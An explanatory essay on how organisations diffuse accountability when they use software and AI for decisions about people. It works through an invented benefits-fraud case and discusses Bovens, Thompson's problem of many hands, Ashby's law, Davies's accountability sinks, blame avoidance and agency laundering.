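# How organisations diffuse responsibility when they deploy AI for decisions

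## Who can be asked to answer for an automated decision

Organisations now use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as which benefit claims to check, who gets a loan and which posts to take down. When such a decision is wrong, the person affected may struggle to find anyone who will explain it, correct it or pay compensation. This problem is older than AI, because large organisations have always spread their decisions over many people. Political scientists were writing about the consequences by 1980. People disagree about what automation adds to the problem.

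### An invented case

A benefits agency buys a fraud score from a software vendor to find overpayments. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up a dozen weighted factors. One factor compares the income a claimant declares with a payroll file that the vendor licenses from a data supplier. A claimant changes jobs in March, and the payroll file counts one month of her wages twice. Her score is 83. The agency's manager has set the threshold at 70, so her case joins sixty others in a caseworker's queue that day. The caseworker sees the score but not the factors behind it, and approves the case. The agency then writes to tell the claimant that she must repay £2,400, although she owes nothing.

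Seven parties had a hand in this or could undo some of it.

| Who | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Minister (in a private firm, the board) | The savings target and a one-page summary | The programme, its budget and its aims |
| Manager | The threshold, and how many cases each caseworker clears in a day | The threshold, the workload, whether to keep sending demands |
| Procurement team | The contract, and which tests the vendor promised | A good deal before signing, very little after |
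| Vendor | The factors, the weights and the results on old test cases | The score, though not what the agency does with it |
| Data supplier | That the file sometimes counts wages twice when people change jobs | The file |
| Caseworker | The claimant's own records, given time to open them | This one case, by declining to approve it |
| Appeal body | The claimant's evidence and the agency's letter | This one debt |

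The data supplier knows that the file counts wages twice when someone changes jobs, but doesn't know that demands for money depend on it. The manager who could stop the demands immediately has never heard of the error. If the claimant appeals and wins, the appeal body cancels her debt, but the error remains in the file and will affect the next person who changes jobs.

In 2021 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, realised it could match its Child Benefit records against Home Office airline data to identify claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. It ran a pilot in 2024 and a first rollout in 2025. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in that rollout. HMRC confirmed that 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot. The Public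 Accounts Committee of the House of Commons, summarising another committee's findings, notes that HMRC had removed employment checks when it expanded the scheme. HMRC still estimates gross savings of £366 million by 2029-30. But the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* calls HMRC's governance insufficient and finds that it did not consider the impact on claimants.

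### What it means to be accountable

Whether anyone is accountable for the £2,400 demand depends on what "accountable" means, and people use the word for everything from openness to good service. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability narrowly enough that one can check whether it is missing. He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences.

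Some scholars think accountability requires only reporting and debate. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only giving out information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but still get people redress.

Publishing information is not accountability by this test. If the agency put all twelve weights on its website, that would help a court or a journalist, but nobody at the agency would yet have had to answer a question.

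Bovens lists five sorts of forum that a public body faces, and each would ask different questions. Parliament and the press would ask the minister about the policy. A court would ask whether the demand was lawful, and an auditor whether the scheme was worth the money. A professional association could ask a member, such as a data scientist, whether her testing met its standards. Charities and claimants' groups would ask how the agency treats people. Bovens leaves open whether such groups are full forums, since they often have no power to judge or penalise.

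The claimant's own place in this scheme is less settled. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), a person harmed through blameworthy action almost always becomes a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead treats regulators as the forum and places her with the public, a third party alongside the actor and the forum, with courts often arbitrating when the parties contest a harm. The second account seems closer to what she would experience. She can force some kind of answer from the agency by appealing, which makes her a forum of sorts for the agency, but she has no way to make the vendor reply.

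Even a body entitled to ask for answers can get little information. In October 2026 a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, asked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and what share of those referrals had proved justified. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no referral figures. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, since checking a claim for accuracy is a different step from investigating fraud, but the MP's question as worded did not cover the reviews.

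### Cause, blame, liability and repair

Who must answer for an automated decision is a separate question from who caused the harm, who deserves blame and who has to pay. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of "responsible", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the loosest kind. An actor has it by being *a* cause of the outcome, and the suggested test is whether the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for that outcome. The supplier's double count, the vendor's weighting, the manager's threshold and the caseworker's approval all meet this test.

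Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a post. Porter and colleagues want these to be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. The caseworker's duty to check flagged cases may not be achievable, since sixty-one cases in an eight-hour day leave her about eight minutes for each. If the manager also rates her by how fast she clears the queue, her duty to check cases conflicts with her duty to work quickly.

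Being legally liable means that one can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. For negligence, common-law courts look for a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. A party can also be liable without being at fault, as when an employer is liable for a wrong that its employee committed.

Moral responsibility has the most conditions. The person must have helped cause the result, been able to act otherwise, and been in a position to foresee the result. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that others can expect. Porter and colleagues rule out the software itself as a candidate for liability or blame, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise.

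The duty to put things right should be included with these four, and someone can have this duty without meeting any of the conditions for blame. For example, a manager who takes over the month after the letter went out did nothing wrong, but she still has to get the file fixed.

In the benefits case, all of these can occur separately. The minister may have to answer in parliament for a demand she neither knew of nor could have foreseen, which would make her accountable but not to blame. An engineer at the vendor who noticed the odd payroll figures and kept quiet would deserve some blame, but quite possibly no forum would ever question him. The agency might lose in court and pay compensation without the claimant ever learning why her score was 83. Or the appeal body might give her a remedy by cancelling the debt, without anyone explaining anything. She may still reasonably want to know why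 the agency picked her and whether it will do so again.

### The problem of many hands

Even a forum with full powers runs into the problem of many hands when it tries to find the person responsible. Dennis Thompson (1980) gave the problem this name in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them.

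Thompson argued that placing all responsibility on the person at the top distorts the idea of responsibility, and so does spreading it over the whole group. He preferred to keep judging individuals by whether their acts helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily, and to examine closely the excuses that officials offer under each criterion.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines those excuses, which fit the benefits case rather well. The caseworker can point out that a colleague would have approved the demand if she had not. Thompson replies that this excuse would also clear the colleague and everyone else in the office, leaving nobody responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The manager can plead that he knew nothing about the double counting, but that excuses him only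 if his ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. He can be responsible without having foreseen this exact fault, if a competent official would expect errors of this kind when hurried staff check bought-in data. The procurement team can say "we had no choice", but officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose the range of options, and they remain responsible for what they picked from it.

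Thompson concedes that individual faults still do not fully account for the harm. People who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though they usually should have. The harm can also be larger than the sum of everyone's faults. If the payroll error produces ten thousand false demands, each caseworker has made a few dozen small mistakes, and no individual has done anything as bad as the total.

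The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) traces the overdoses to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the design and poor follow-up of accident reports. Without the other failures, any one person's negligence might not have killed anyone.

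It is debatable how much responsibility is left over once individuals have answered for their parts. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply to Thompson that people are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing "in principle", and that they do so mainly because of the method they use to look for it. The benefits case partly supports this view, since the manager can answer for the threshold, the supplier for the file, and the vendor for not testing what it licensed. Together, these account for much of the harm. But this helps the claimant less, because she received one letter and would need to bring several complaints to several bodies, some of which have no duty to hear her.

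Bovens describes four ways a forum can decide who should answer for an organisation's conduct. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor, start at the top and let superiors deal with their own staff, hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, or judge each person by their own contribution. HMRC's dealings with parliament included the second approach. In September 2026 its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to the chair of the Treasury Committee to welcome the auditors' report and recognise the importance of its findings. A reply from the chief executive gives parliament someone to question, but it may not show who decided to drop the employment checks.

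Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, prefers to designate overseers in advance who must watch for structural defects and are held accountable if they miss one or fail to act on it. He admits the irony that this involves more people.

### Rules, scores, models and agents

Everything so far applies even if the agency's software is simple. But the kind of system affects what the people around it can know.

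A fixed rule is a test that somebody wrote down, such as HMRC's 12 weeks abroad. A statistical score, like the one in the invented case, adds up factors using weights that analysts estimate from past cases. Anyone who can see the weights can work out why a score is high. A learned model is trained on data to sort cases, and nobody writes it a complete set of instructions, so its outputs are harder to predict and often harder to explain. An AI agent, usually a large language model with access to other software, carries out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement.

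Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think that AI agents strain accountability most, because no single person oversees the process that produces their decisions. They go further than Thompson, arguing that in some arrangements accountability is unachievable however hard people try, because no actor exists who could answer for the decision, and that only changing the arrangement would help.

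In simpler systems, you can usually find where the human judgement went. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a paper on Canada's visa triage system, describes algorithms in government as often shifting discretion to other people and stages instead of eliminating it. In the benefits case, the manager took over much of the caseworker's old discretion by choosing the number 70.

### Four accounts of why nobody answers

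One account is that organisations turn decisions into procedure until no identifiable person is responsible for them and complaints reach nobody who could change them. The writer Dan Davies calls this an accountability sink. A second account is that managers and ministers choose automation partly because it will keep blame away from them. Some philosophers argue instead that learning systems create a responsibility gap, where someone seemingly should be responsible for a harm but nobody had enough control or knowledge. Madeleine Elish argues that blame does fall on someone, usually the nearest human, who serves as a "moral crumple zone" for a system that he or she barely controlled.

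These explanations differ on whether anyone intends to diffuse responsibility. A manager who buys a scoring system to avoid blame does. An organisation's structure can diffuse responsibility without anyone intending it, and a responsibility gap would arise even if the manager wanted to be answerable.

They also disagree about whether automation reduces blame at all. A manager who automates for protection expects that it will, but in a crumple zone the blame only shifts from the manager to the caseworker.

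Whether review, appeal or law can restore responsibility may depend on how it was diffused. A better appeal route might help where an organisation's structure blocks complaints. It would do little where nobody could have foreseen the harm, though a statute could still make someone liable. If blame tends to fall on the human closest to the decision, an agency that adds a human reviewer may only be adding someone to blame.

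## Organisations as systems that absorb blame

Davies started with the idea of an accountability sink. Trying to tell harmful sinks from necessary ones led him to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The cybernetic explanation doesn't assume bad motives. An organisation meets more kinds of case than it has responses for, so it gets some of them wrong, and it lacks the capacity to hear about most of its mistakes.

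### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out the mathematics in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The *variety* of a thing is the number of distinct states it can take, so a light switch has a variety of two. Ashby described control as a game played on a table. Each row is a disturbance from outside, each column is a response available to the controller, and each cell is the resulting outcome. After a disturbance occurs, the controller picks a response to try to get an acceptable outcome.

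Ashby set aside tables that make the controller's job too easy. In the ones he kept, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes. Suppose the benefits agency sends the same demand for £2,400 to three claimants. The first owes £2,400 and ends up even. The second owes £900 and ends up £1,500 short. The third owes nothing and loses the whole £2,400.

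Suppose claimants' circumstances come in 1,000 kinds, and the agency allows its staff 8 responses, such as closing the case, asking for payslips or sending the standard demand. Suppose also that the same response never produces the same outcome for two different kinds of circumstances. Any one outcome can then occur for at most 8 of the 1,000 kinds, so there must be at least 1,000 ÷ 8 = 125 distinct outcomes across all of them, even if staff always choose the best response. If the only acceptable outcome is that the claimant ends up with exactly what the law allows her, staff can reach it for at most 8 kinds of case.

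Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the 1,000 kinds of case have about 10 bits of variety and the 8 responses have 3. That leaves about 7 bits of variety in the outcomes that the agency cannot control. Doubling the number of responses to 16 removes only one more bit and leaves at least 63 outcomes. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, once a controller is doing as well as it can, only a larger variety of responses will reduce the variety of outcomes further.

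The controller also has to know which disturbance it faces, so its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Ashby wrote that Hitler, as a regulator, amounted to "just 1 man-power", though people commonly called his control over Germany total. By the same reasoning, a minister who reads a one-page summary cannot correct the mistakes of thousands of caseworkers, whatever her formal powers.

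Ashby conceded that only the future could test his remark about Hitler. His law needs no test because it is a theorem about tables, but a real agency may not match the table. Several kinds of case often end the same way after the same response. For instance, a late payment leaves claimants with savings in much the same state, whatever caused the delay. Ashby allowed for such repeated outcomes. If each outcome can appear 25 times in a column instead of once, the minimum in the benefits example drops from 125 outcomes to 5.

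Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this effect buffering and notes that the popular slogan "only variety can destroy variety" ignores it. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet this is normally enough to find food and avoid poison. In *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, Berrisford (2019) calls applications of the law to human institutions arguably "more art than science".

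Davies accepts part of this. He told Salon in 2025 that information has no clear measure once people are involved, because the amount depends on the context. He compares the law to the demand curves that economists reason with but cannot measure. So nobody should take the 125 as a fact about any real agency. The law still implies that an agency with fewer responses and less information will leave more people with the wrong result, unless their cases are so alike that the differences don't matter.

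### How managers cope with too much information

Stafford Beer, a management consultant who began in a British steel company after the Second World War, applied these ideas to firms. No manager can match the variety of everything that happens below them, so each has to reduce the information that reaches them. Beer called this attenuation. The minister's one-page summary reduces sixty-one cases a day from each caseworker to a few totals.

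Managers also treat the units beneath them as black boxes, knowing what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. In his Salon interview, Davies gives the example of a finance minister who needs to sell government bonds. She relies on traders, who rely on other people to settle the trades, who rely on a telephone network, which runs on electricity that somebody else generates. People at each level give instructions to the level below without knowing how anyone will carry them out. Davies thinks anyone who tried to understand all of it would go mad or, more likely, never finish.

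Beer turned the black box into a method with what he called a resource bargain. A unit may organise itself however it likes, as long as it does its job and stays within the agreed resources. Its managers leave it alone until something looks wrong, a practice known as management by exception. Beer tried this on a national scale in Chile in the early 1970s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Stafford Beer*, the software there would take in production figures and report only variables that had left their normal range, such as supplies of raw materials.

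The weakness is that a manager sees an exception only if it affects something that somebody chose to measure. Suppose the manager at the benefits agency watches two numbers, demands sent and money recovered. The payroll file's double counting raises both, so the fault looks like good work and he has no reason to look inside the system. A manager who also tracked how many demands were overturned on appeal would be more likely to notice the fault, but only if wrongly accused claimants appealed.

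In his 1985 book *Diagnosing the System for Organizations*, Beer wrote that "the purpose of a system is what it does", according to the quotation page *Anthony Stafford Beer*. He added that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. He wanted observers to infer the purpose from the system's actions and give little weight to what its designers or managers claim. Similarly, Davies said in an interview with the New Books Network that a system has no incentives, since it isn't conscious, but has "consistent patterns of response to stimuli".

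Taken literally, Beer's line is false. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that it would mean a cancer hospital's purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the acronym of Beer's phrase), Alexander agrees that when a system keeps failing and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it has a hidden purpose, but he objects that the phrase treats a hidden purpose as the only possible explanation. Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander* defends the phrase as a useful heuristic.

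Beer's heuristic is most useful once the people in charge know about the failure. If the benefits agency has known for a year that a tenth of its demands are false and still sends them, a claimant can learn very little from its mission statement about what to expect. But the heuristic doesn't show who wanted the false demands, or whether anyone did.

### How a decision loses its owner

In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies describes how an organisation replaces case-by-case judgement with a policy, then has it applied by people who have no authority to depart from it. For example, an airline passenger who loses her seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points can complain to the gate attendant, but the attendant can't give the seat back and company policy forbids passing her on to anyone who could. In a passage quoted in the essay *Accountability sinks*, Davies writes that the airline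 can speak to her with the anonymous voice of a corporation, while she has to talk back to it as if it were a person. He says that good people walk away furious instead of shouting at the attendant as bad people do.

An organisation can absorb blame without a written policy. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on Davies's book, recounts his example of Fox News, which repeatedly broadcast false stories about voting machines. Nobody there seems to have decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep the audience figures up, and that led to the false stories.

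The last step is to cut off feedback. According to Davies, a sink works only if it stops the affected person's reaction from changing how the system operates. Angry passengers don't threaten the airline's seating policy as long as only the gate staff hear their complaints.

Davies sums this up in what he calls the fundamental law of accountability: you can be accountable for a decision exactly as far as you can change it, and vice versa. This explains why shouting at the gate attendant is pointless. But the law is too strong for past decisions. A retired manager can no longer change the threshold of 70 she set, but parliament can reasonably call her in to ask why she chose it. The law works better if it refers to the power someone had at the time. Even then, power isn't enough, because a person who could have changed a decision may not know how it was made. A Working Library therefore adds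 a requirement from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who treats an account as something one tells. The accountable person also needs the story of how people made the decision.

Davies's most memorable case, which involved no software, began in April 1999, when a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam without the necessary import papers. The airline could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error and send them back. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered them destroyed, and airport staff put all 440 into an industrial shredder designed for newborn chicks.

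KLM's management later called the order unethical, "in this form and without feasible alternatives". It said the employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies takes the latter phrase to imply that the only safeguard was a vague hope that workers in a shed would overrule the government if the result looked grotesque enough, and that probably nobody had ever told them this was expected. He doesn't think it realistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and act independently on the hundredth.

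In Ashby's terms, the procedure had three responses to a crate of animals: send them on, send them back, or destroy them. Missing papers ruled out sending the squirrels on, and nobody could send them back, which left destroying them. The people who wrote the rules had apparently assumed that destroying animals would be rare and would serve mostly as a threat to make importers careful with their paperwork.

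### What software changes

All of Davies's steps predate computers. A Working Library concludes that the "accountability-washing" an AI provides is an expanded version of an old service. That seems right about the structure, but software changes some of the steps more than others.

Turning a decision into a policy becomes easier, and a technical limit can become a policy almost by accident. *Accountability sinks* describes a credit company whose cards had room for names of up to 24 characters. When employees noticed that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided to reject those applications because redesigning the card for so few people wasn't worth it. The applicants never learned why. The essay doesn't name the company, so this is an anecdote, but the only technology it involves is a fixed limit on length.

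The bigger change is that software can replace the person who applies the policy. The workers at Schiphol could have refused to use the shredder, however unlikely that was. If software approves cases and sends demands by itself, no worker is there to refuse. A caseworker who opened a few dozen files might also have noticed that all of them involved someone who had just changed jobs, but with software the agency can send ten thousand letters overnight, long before an appeal body hears the first complaint.

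Ashby's law sometimes favours automation. A computer can work out a separate figure for every claimant, which gives it far more than 8 responses, and in simple cases this works better than a standard letter. The problem is then the information it receives. If the payroll file shows the same total for a woman who earned twice as much in March and a woman whose wages it counted twice, the software will treat them identically, however many different letters it can write.

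A chatbot on the complaints page has the same limit. It can phrase an apology in thousands of ways, but if it has no power to cancel a debt or pass a complaint to someone who can, the outcome for the claimant is the same.

Software could also repair the link that Davies thinks accountability sinks break. It can record every decision and every successful appeal, so an agency could easily see which factors lead to the most overturned demands. The payroll file would soon stand out as one of them. Davies suggests using algorithmic systems to gather information from the public, though organisations may not act on that information.

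### Why complex societies need some sinks

Davies set out to write a book about how terrible all this was and how managers were bad people. He told Salon that after about a year of writing, he realised that a modern industrial society can't run on individuals who make every decision and answer for each one personally. It needs systems, and in some matters it needs consistency. For example, people want a judge to follow written rules, even though they complain when an official hides behind a written policy.

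In his blog post *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, Davies separates two origins of these sinks. Managers build some to protect themselves, while others come with making decisions on an industrial scale. He borrows an example from a book on policy fiascos by Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart. One can blame the 1986 Challenger disaster on a decision at the contractor Morton Thiokol to disregard warnings about rubber seals in the cold, on poor communication between Thiokol and NASA, on NASA's move away from calling off launches at any sign of doubt, or on a budget fight that pushed the agency to keep launching. Davies thinks that all of these explanations can be true at once, and that the level investigators choose depends heavily on whom they want to find responsible. He gives too little weight to the fact that some of the explanations identify people who could have stopped the launch that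 morning.

*Accountability sinks* defends arrangements that shield people from blame more fully. Academic tenure lets scientists pursue unfashionable research without justifying it to administrators, and managers at places like Bell Labs protected researchers from demands for quick results. After an outage, Google's engineers write "blameless postmortems", reports on the causes that don't accuse any person or team, because staff who fear punishment will hide problems.

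The essay's most persuasive case is a crash at Los Angeles airport in 1991. Robin Lee Wascher, an air traffic controller, cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had left a small commuter plane waiting, and 35 people died. She worked out what had happened and went back to the control tower to tell her supervisor. Nobody punished her, so investigators could look at the broken radar, the poor visibility and the extra duties that distracted controllers. Her colleagues insisted that the same thing could have happened to any of them. If they were right, sacking her would have left the runway just as dangerous.

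Davies wanted a way to tell good sinks from bad ones, and his point about feedback supplies most of it. A blameless review and the airline's policy both reduce personal blame. But the review protects the person who made the mistake so that senior staff hear about it and the organisation can learn, while the policy protects whoever wrote it by preventing information from getting past the gate staff.

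Courts pass this test reasonably well. A judge who applies a harsh statute correctly takes no personal blame for it, but she has to give reasons, the losing side can usually appeal, and parliament can change the statute. A benefits agency whose caseworkers follow a fixed rule could also pass if claimants got reasons and successful appeals led someone to correct the rule. The agency in the invented case fails because the appeal body cancels one debt but leaves the payroll file unchanged.

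Tenure is a harder case, because it exists to stop certain complaints from having any effect. It is tolerable because the university that grants it bears the losses and knows in advance that some research will come to nothing, just as a venture capital fund plans for many of its start-ups to fail. The claimant, by contrast, never agreed to bear the agency's errors and can't go to another agency. A sink that blocks complaints is therefore easier to defend when the people who bear the consequences of its mistakes chose to take the risk.

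Blameless reviews suit air traffic control because controllers don't gain from crashes, but in a procurement office they would protect anyone who steered contracts towards friends. They also don't compensate anyone, so they can exist alongside an airline's duty to pay the bereaved but can't replace it.

### Levi's objection: power, not communication

Margaret Levi, a political scientist at Stanford, admires Davies's book but thinks it neglects politics. In the Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback*, she argues that better communication is necessary but "hardly sufficient", because powerful people can hear a complaint and still ignore it.

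Levi's example is the Colorado River. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers in the American Southwest plots whose size suited the wetter Midwest. Most of the settlers failed, and wealthier farmers accumulated the land. In 1922 the states along the river agreed a compact to divide the water, which worsened competition between them. Powerful farmers and cities pushed for dams. The authorities ignored Mexico, weaker states, small farmers and indigenous peoples, and kept ignoring the science as it improved. Levi attributes this to power and politics, and explicitly rules out an accountability sink; nobody needed to hide the harm from the people in charge.

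She adds that feedback conflicts. Farmers and cities both want more water, and even a perfect channel for hearing them doesn't settle who should get it. At the benefits agency, some taxpayers want faster recovery of overpayments while claimants want more careful checks, and somebody has to choose between these demands.

Davies has a partial reply. He told Salon that the rise of shareholder power since the 1970s was "real, brutal class war" between the owners of capital and the managers of companies. Investors loaded firms with debt partly to discipline those managers, which left the firms with only one thing to attend to, whether they could make their payments. On this view, people often exercise power by deciding which information an organisation will discard. Davies also calls the market "a fantastic accountability sink" for politicians, who can blame the bond market for choices they made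 themselves. An accountability sink can therefore serve the powerful, because it is easier to ignore people when their complaints reach no one who would have to refuse them in person.

He could also appeal to the technical meaning of feedback, a signal that changes what the system does next. In a passage from *The Unaccountability Machine* that a reader highlighted, he complains that on consumer websites and in human resources departments the word now means messages to the deciders "of a kind which will probably be ignored". By the older meaning, the small farmers on the Colorado gave the authorities no feedback at all, however loudly they protested. But this reply only defines every ignored complaint as a broken link. It doesn't explain why the link is broken, which is what Levi was asking.

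The two explanations predict different things. If the problem is poor communication, a manager who learns about the payroll error should fix it, or at least stop the demands while someone else does. If the problem is power, he will carry on anyway, perhaps because the minister has promised savings and false demands bring in money too. People still argue over whether poor communication or power explains Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

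Davies's remedy is to build "more and better ways" for people to reach whoever is deciding their cases. That should help where managers genuinely don't know what their systems are doing, which Ashby's law suggests is common. But managers who already know would gain no new reason to act, so claimants dealing with them need a forum that can impose consequences.

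## Managers who use automation to avoid blame

Davies's explanation works even if nobody at the agency is trying to escape blame. Other writers, many of them political scientists, think that people in charge often do try to escape it. On this view, the manager at the benefits agency chose an arrangement in which complaints never reach him, or at least preferred it to the alternatives.

### Why politicians give up decisions

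Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a loss counts for twice as much as an equal gain, a minister who takes £100 from one voter and gives it to another becomes less popular overall. Her safest course is often to make no visible choice. So politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass the buck, and sometimes surrender powers they could have used to win votes.

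By the late 1980s, programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget had automatic adjustments for inflation. Without this indexing, members of Congress could vote for higher pensions in an election year and take the credit. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) studied the debates over indexing in six areas, including food stamps and congressional pay, and concluded that legislators often gave up the credit because they worried more about blame. Indexing is a fixed rule, one of the simplest forms of automation. It also has an obvious honest purpose, since pensioners' costs rise with prices, so the self-protective motive is hard to isolate.

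### Three ways to avoid blame

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, divided blame-avoidance strategies into three kinds in his 2010 book *The Blame Game*. Officials who use presentational strategies shape the story the public hears. Those who use agency strategies choose who formally holds a task, and therefore who answers if it goes wrong. Those who use policy strategies choose rules and procedures that leave them no discretion for anyone to criticise.

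A manager who buys a fraud score can call it "objective" when he launches it and blame "a system error" when demands turn out to be false. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that officials can blame an alleged system error when a value judgement actually caused the harm. If the manager set the threshold at 70 knowing that one demand in ten would be false, he decided that claimants should bear the harm from those false demands.

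A manager who contracts out a decision system can blame the vendor, the data supplier and the caseworker when a decision is challenged. Christopher Hood calls this spreading of responsibility an "agency strategy" in *The Blame Game*. In a review of the book, Andrew Massey writes that outsourcing, numerical targets and devolved responsibilities give senior policy makers "a veneer of deniability".

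The threshold is the policy strategy. Once every score of 70 or more goes into the queue, nobody has to defend picking out this claimant. The manager chose the number 70, but only once, perhaps in a meeting about workloads, long before the claimant changed jobs.

Hood expects blame avoidance where people have both a motive and an opportunity for it, for example where officials have careers to protect and their opponents gain from blaming them, but he doesn't think it explains everything. According to Massey, he also sees some good in it, because fear of blame stops people from bending safety rules or taking part in corruption. The same fear might lead the benefits manager to test the payroll file before he sends any demands, though that probably depends on whether he expects a forum to ask him about the testing.

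These strategies may not work. In *Fighting fires in testing times*, a study of two exam fiascos, Hood and his colleagues estimated how officeholders' responses affected the level of blame the next day. The results made them doubt both that shaping the story works well and that delegation protects ministers from criticism when operations fail. But managers may still delegate for protection if they believe it works. Researchers have tested in experiments whether a machine draws blame away from managers.

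### What managers prefer not to know

Weaver and Hood write mainly about government, but the sociologist Robert Jackall studied private companies, interviewing corporate managers and observing them at work. In *Moral mazes*, he describes a hierarchy in which superiors hand details down to their subordinates and take credit for their work. A boss says what he wants and leaves the method to his subordinates, officially to give them autonomy. Jackall thought bosses mainly wanted to get rid of tedious details, but added that the practice "relieves superiors of the burden of too much knowledge".

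The manager at the benefits agency could ask his team to recover 10% more money and let them find a vendor. He takes the credit if recoveries rise, and if the demands are false, he can truthfully say that he never looked at the payroll file. Under Thompson's standard, deliberate ignorance is no excuse, but a forum would first have to show that the manager's ignorance was deliberate.

Jackall's book is good evidence that some managers behave like this, but weaker evidence of how many do. The blogger srconstantin (2019), in *Book Recommendations*, points out that Jackall may have selected the most damning quotes, and that the most cynical managers may have been the most willing to talk. Jackall also did his research in the 1980s, so extending it to people who buy decision software is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. Buying a system lets a manager push details out of the organisation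 altogether, to a vendor whose formula the manager may have no right to see.

### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) defines agency laundering, a wrong that people can commit when they use technology to make decisions. Money launderers hide the source of illegal cash by mixing it with legal income. Similarly, someone who launders agency obscures their own choice by mixing it with the workings of a tool or procedure, which makes it harder for others to demand their reasons.

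One of their cases is the Houston Independent School District, which in 2012 set out to improve teaching by firing its least effective teachers. It used EVAAS, a statistical score from the software company SAS that estimates a teacher's contribution to pupils' results in annual standardised tests. In the first three years, the district "exited" between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the formula was secret. The district also refused to correct any mistakes that were found, saying that it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher and that this might change everyone else's scores. The teachers sued, and a federal court sided with them on due process.

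Under the definition, an organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions. Houston was responsible for hiring and firing its teachers.
2. It makes sure that something else plays a causal part in those decisions. Houston brought in EVAAS.
3. It credits that thing with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. Houston defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress.
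4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself. Rubel and colleagues argue that by talking about pupils' progress, the district hid the fact that it was firing teachers over results they barely controlled. The American Statistical Association had noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores.
5. It therefore fails to account adequately for what happened. The district told teachers that it was firing them for being ineffective, which the score could not really establish.

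It is doubtful that Houston meets the fourth condition, because everyone knew that the district was doing the firing. The district obscured how poor its evidence was, but giving a bad reason for a decision is different from hiding that you made it. The refusal to correct mistakes is a better example, because the district presented its unwillingness to pay for a new analysis partly as a fact about how the software worked.

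The definition doesn't cover every use of a score. In Wisconsin, a judge consulted COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, before giving Eric Loomis a sentence in the maximum range. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also cited independent factors, but it prohibited courts from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, because the trial court still had to justify the sentence itself. They concede that the judge may have chosen his reasons to fit the score, in which case the ruling protects accountability less than they suggest.

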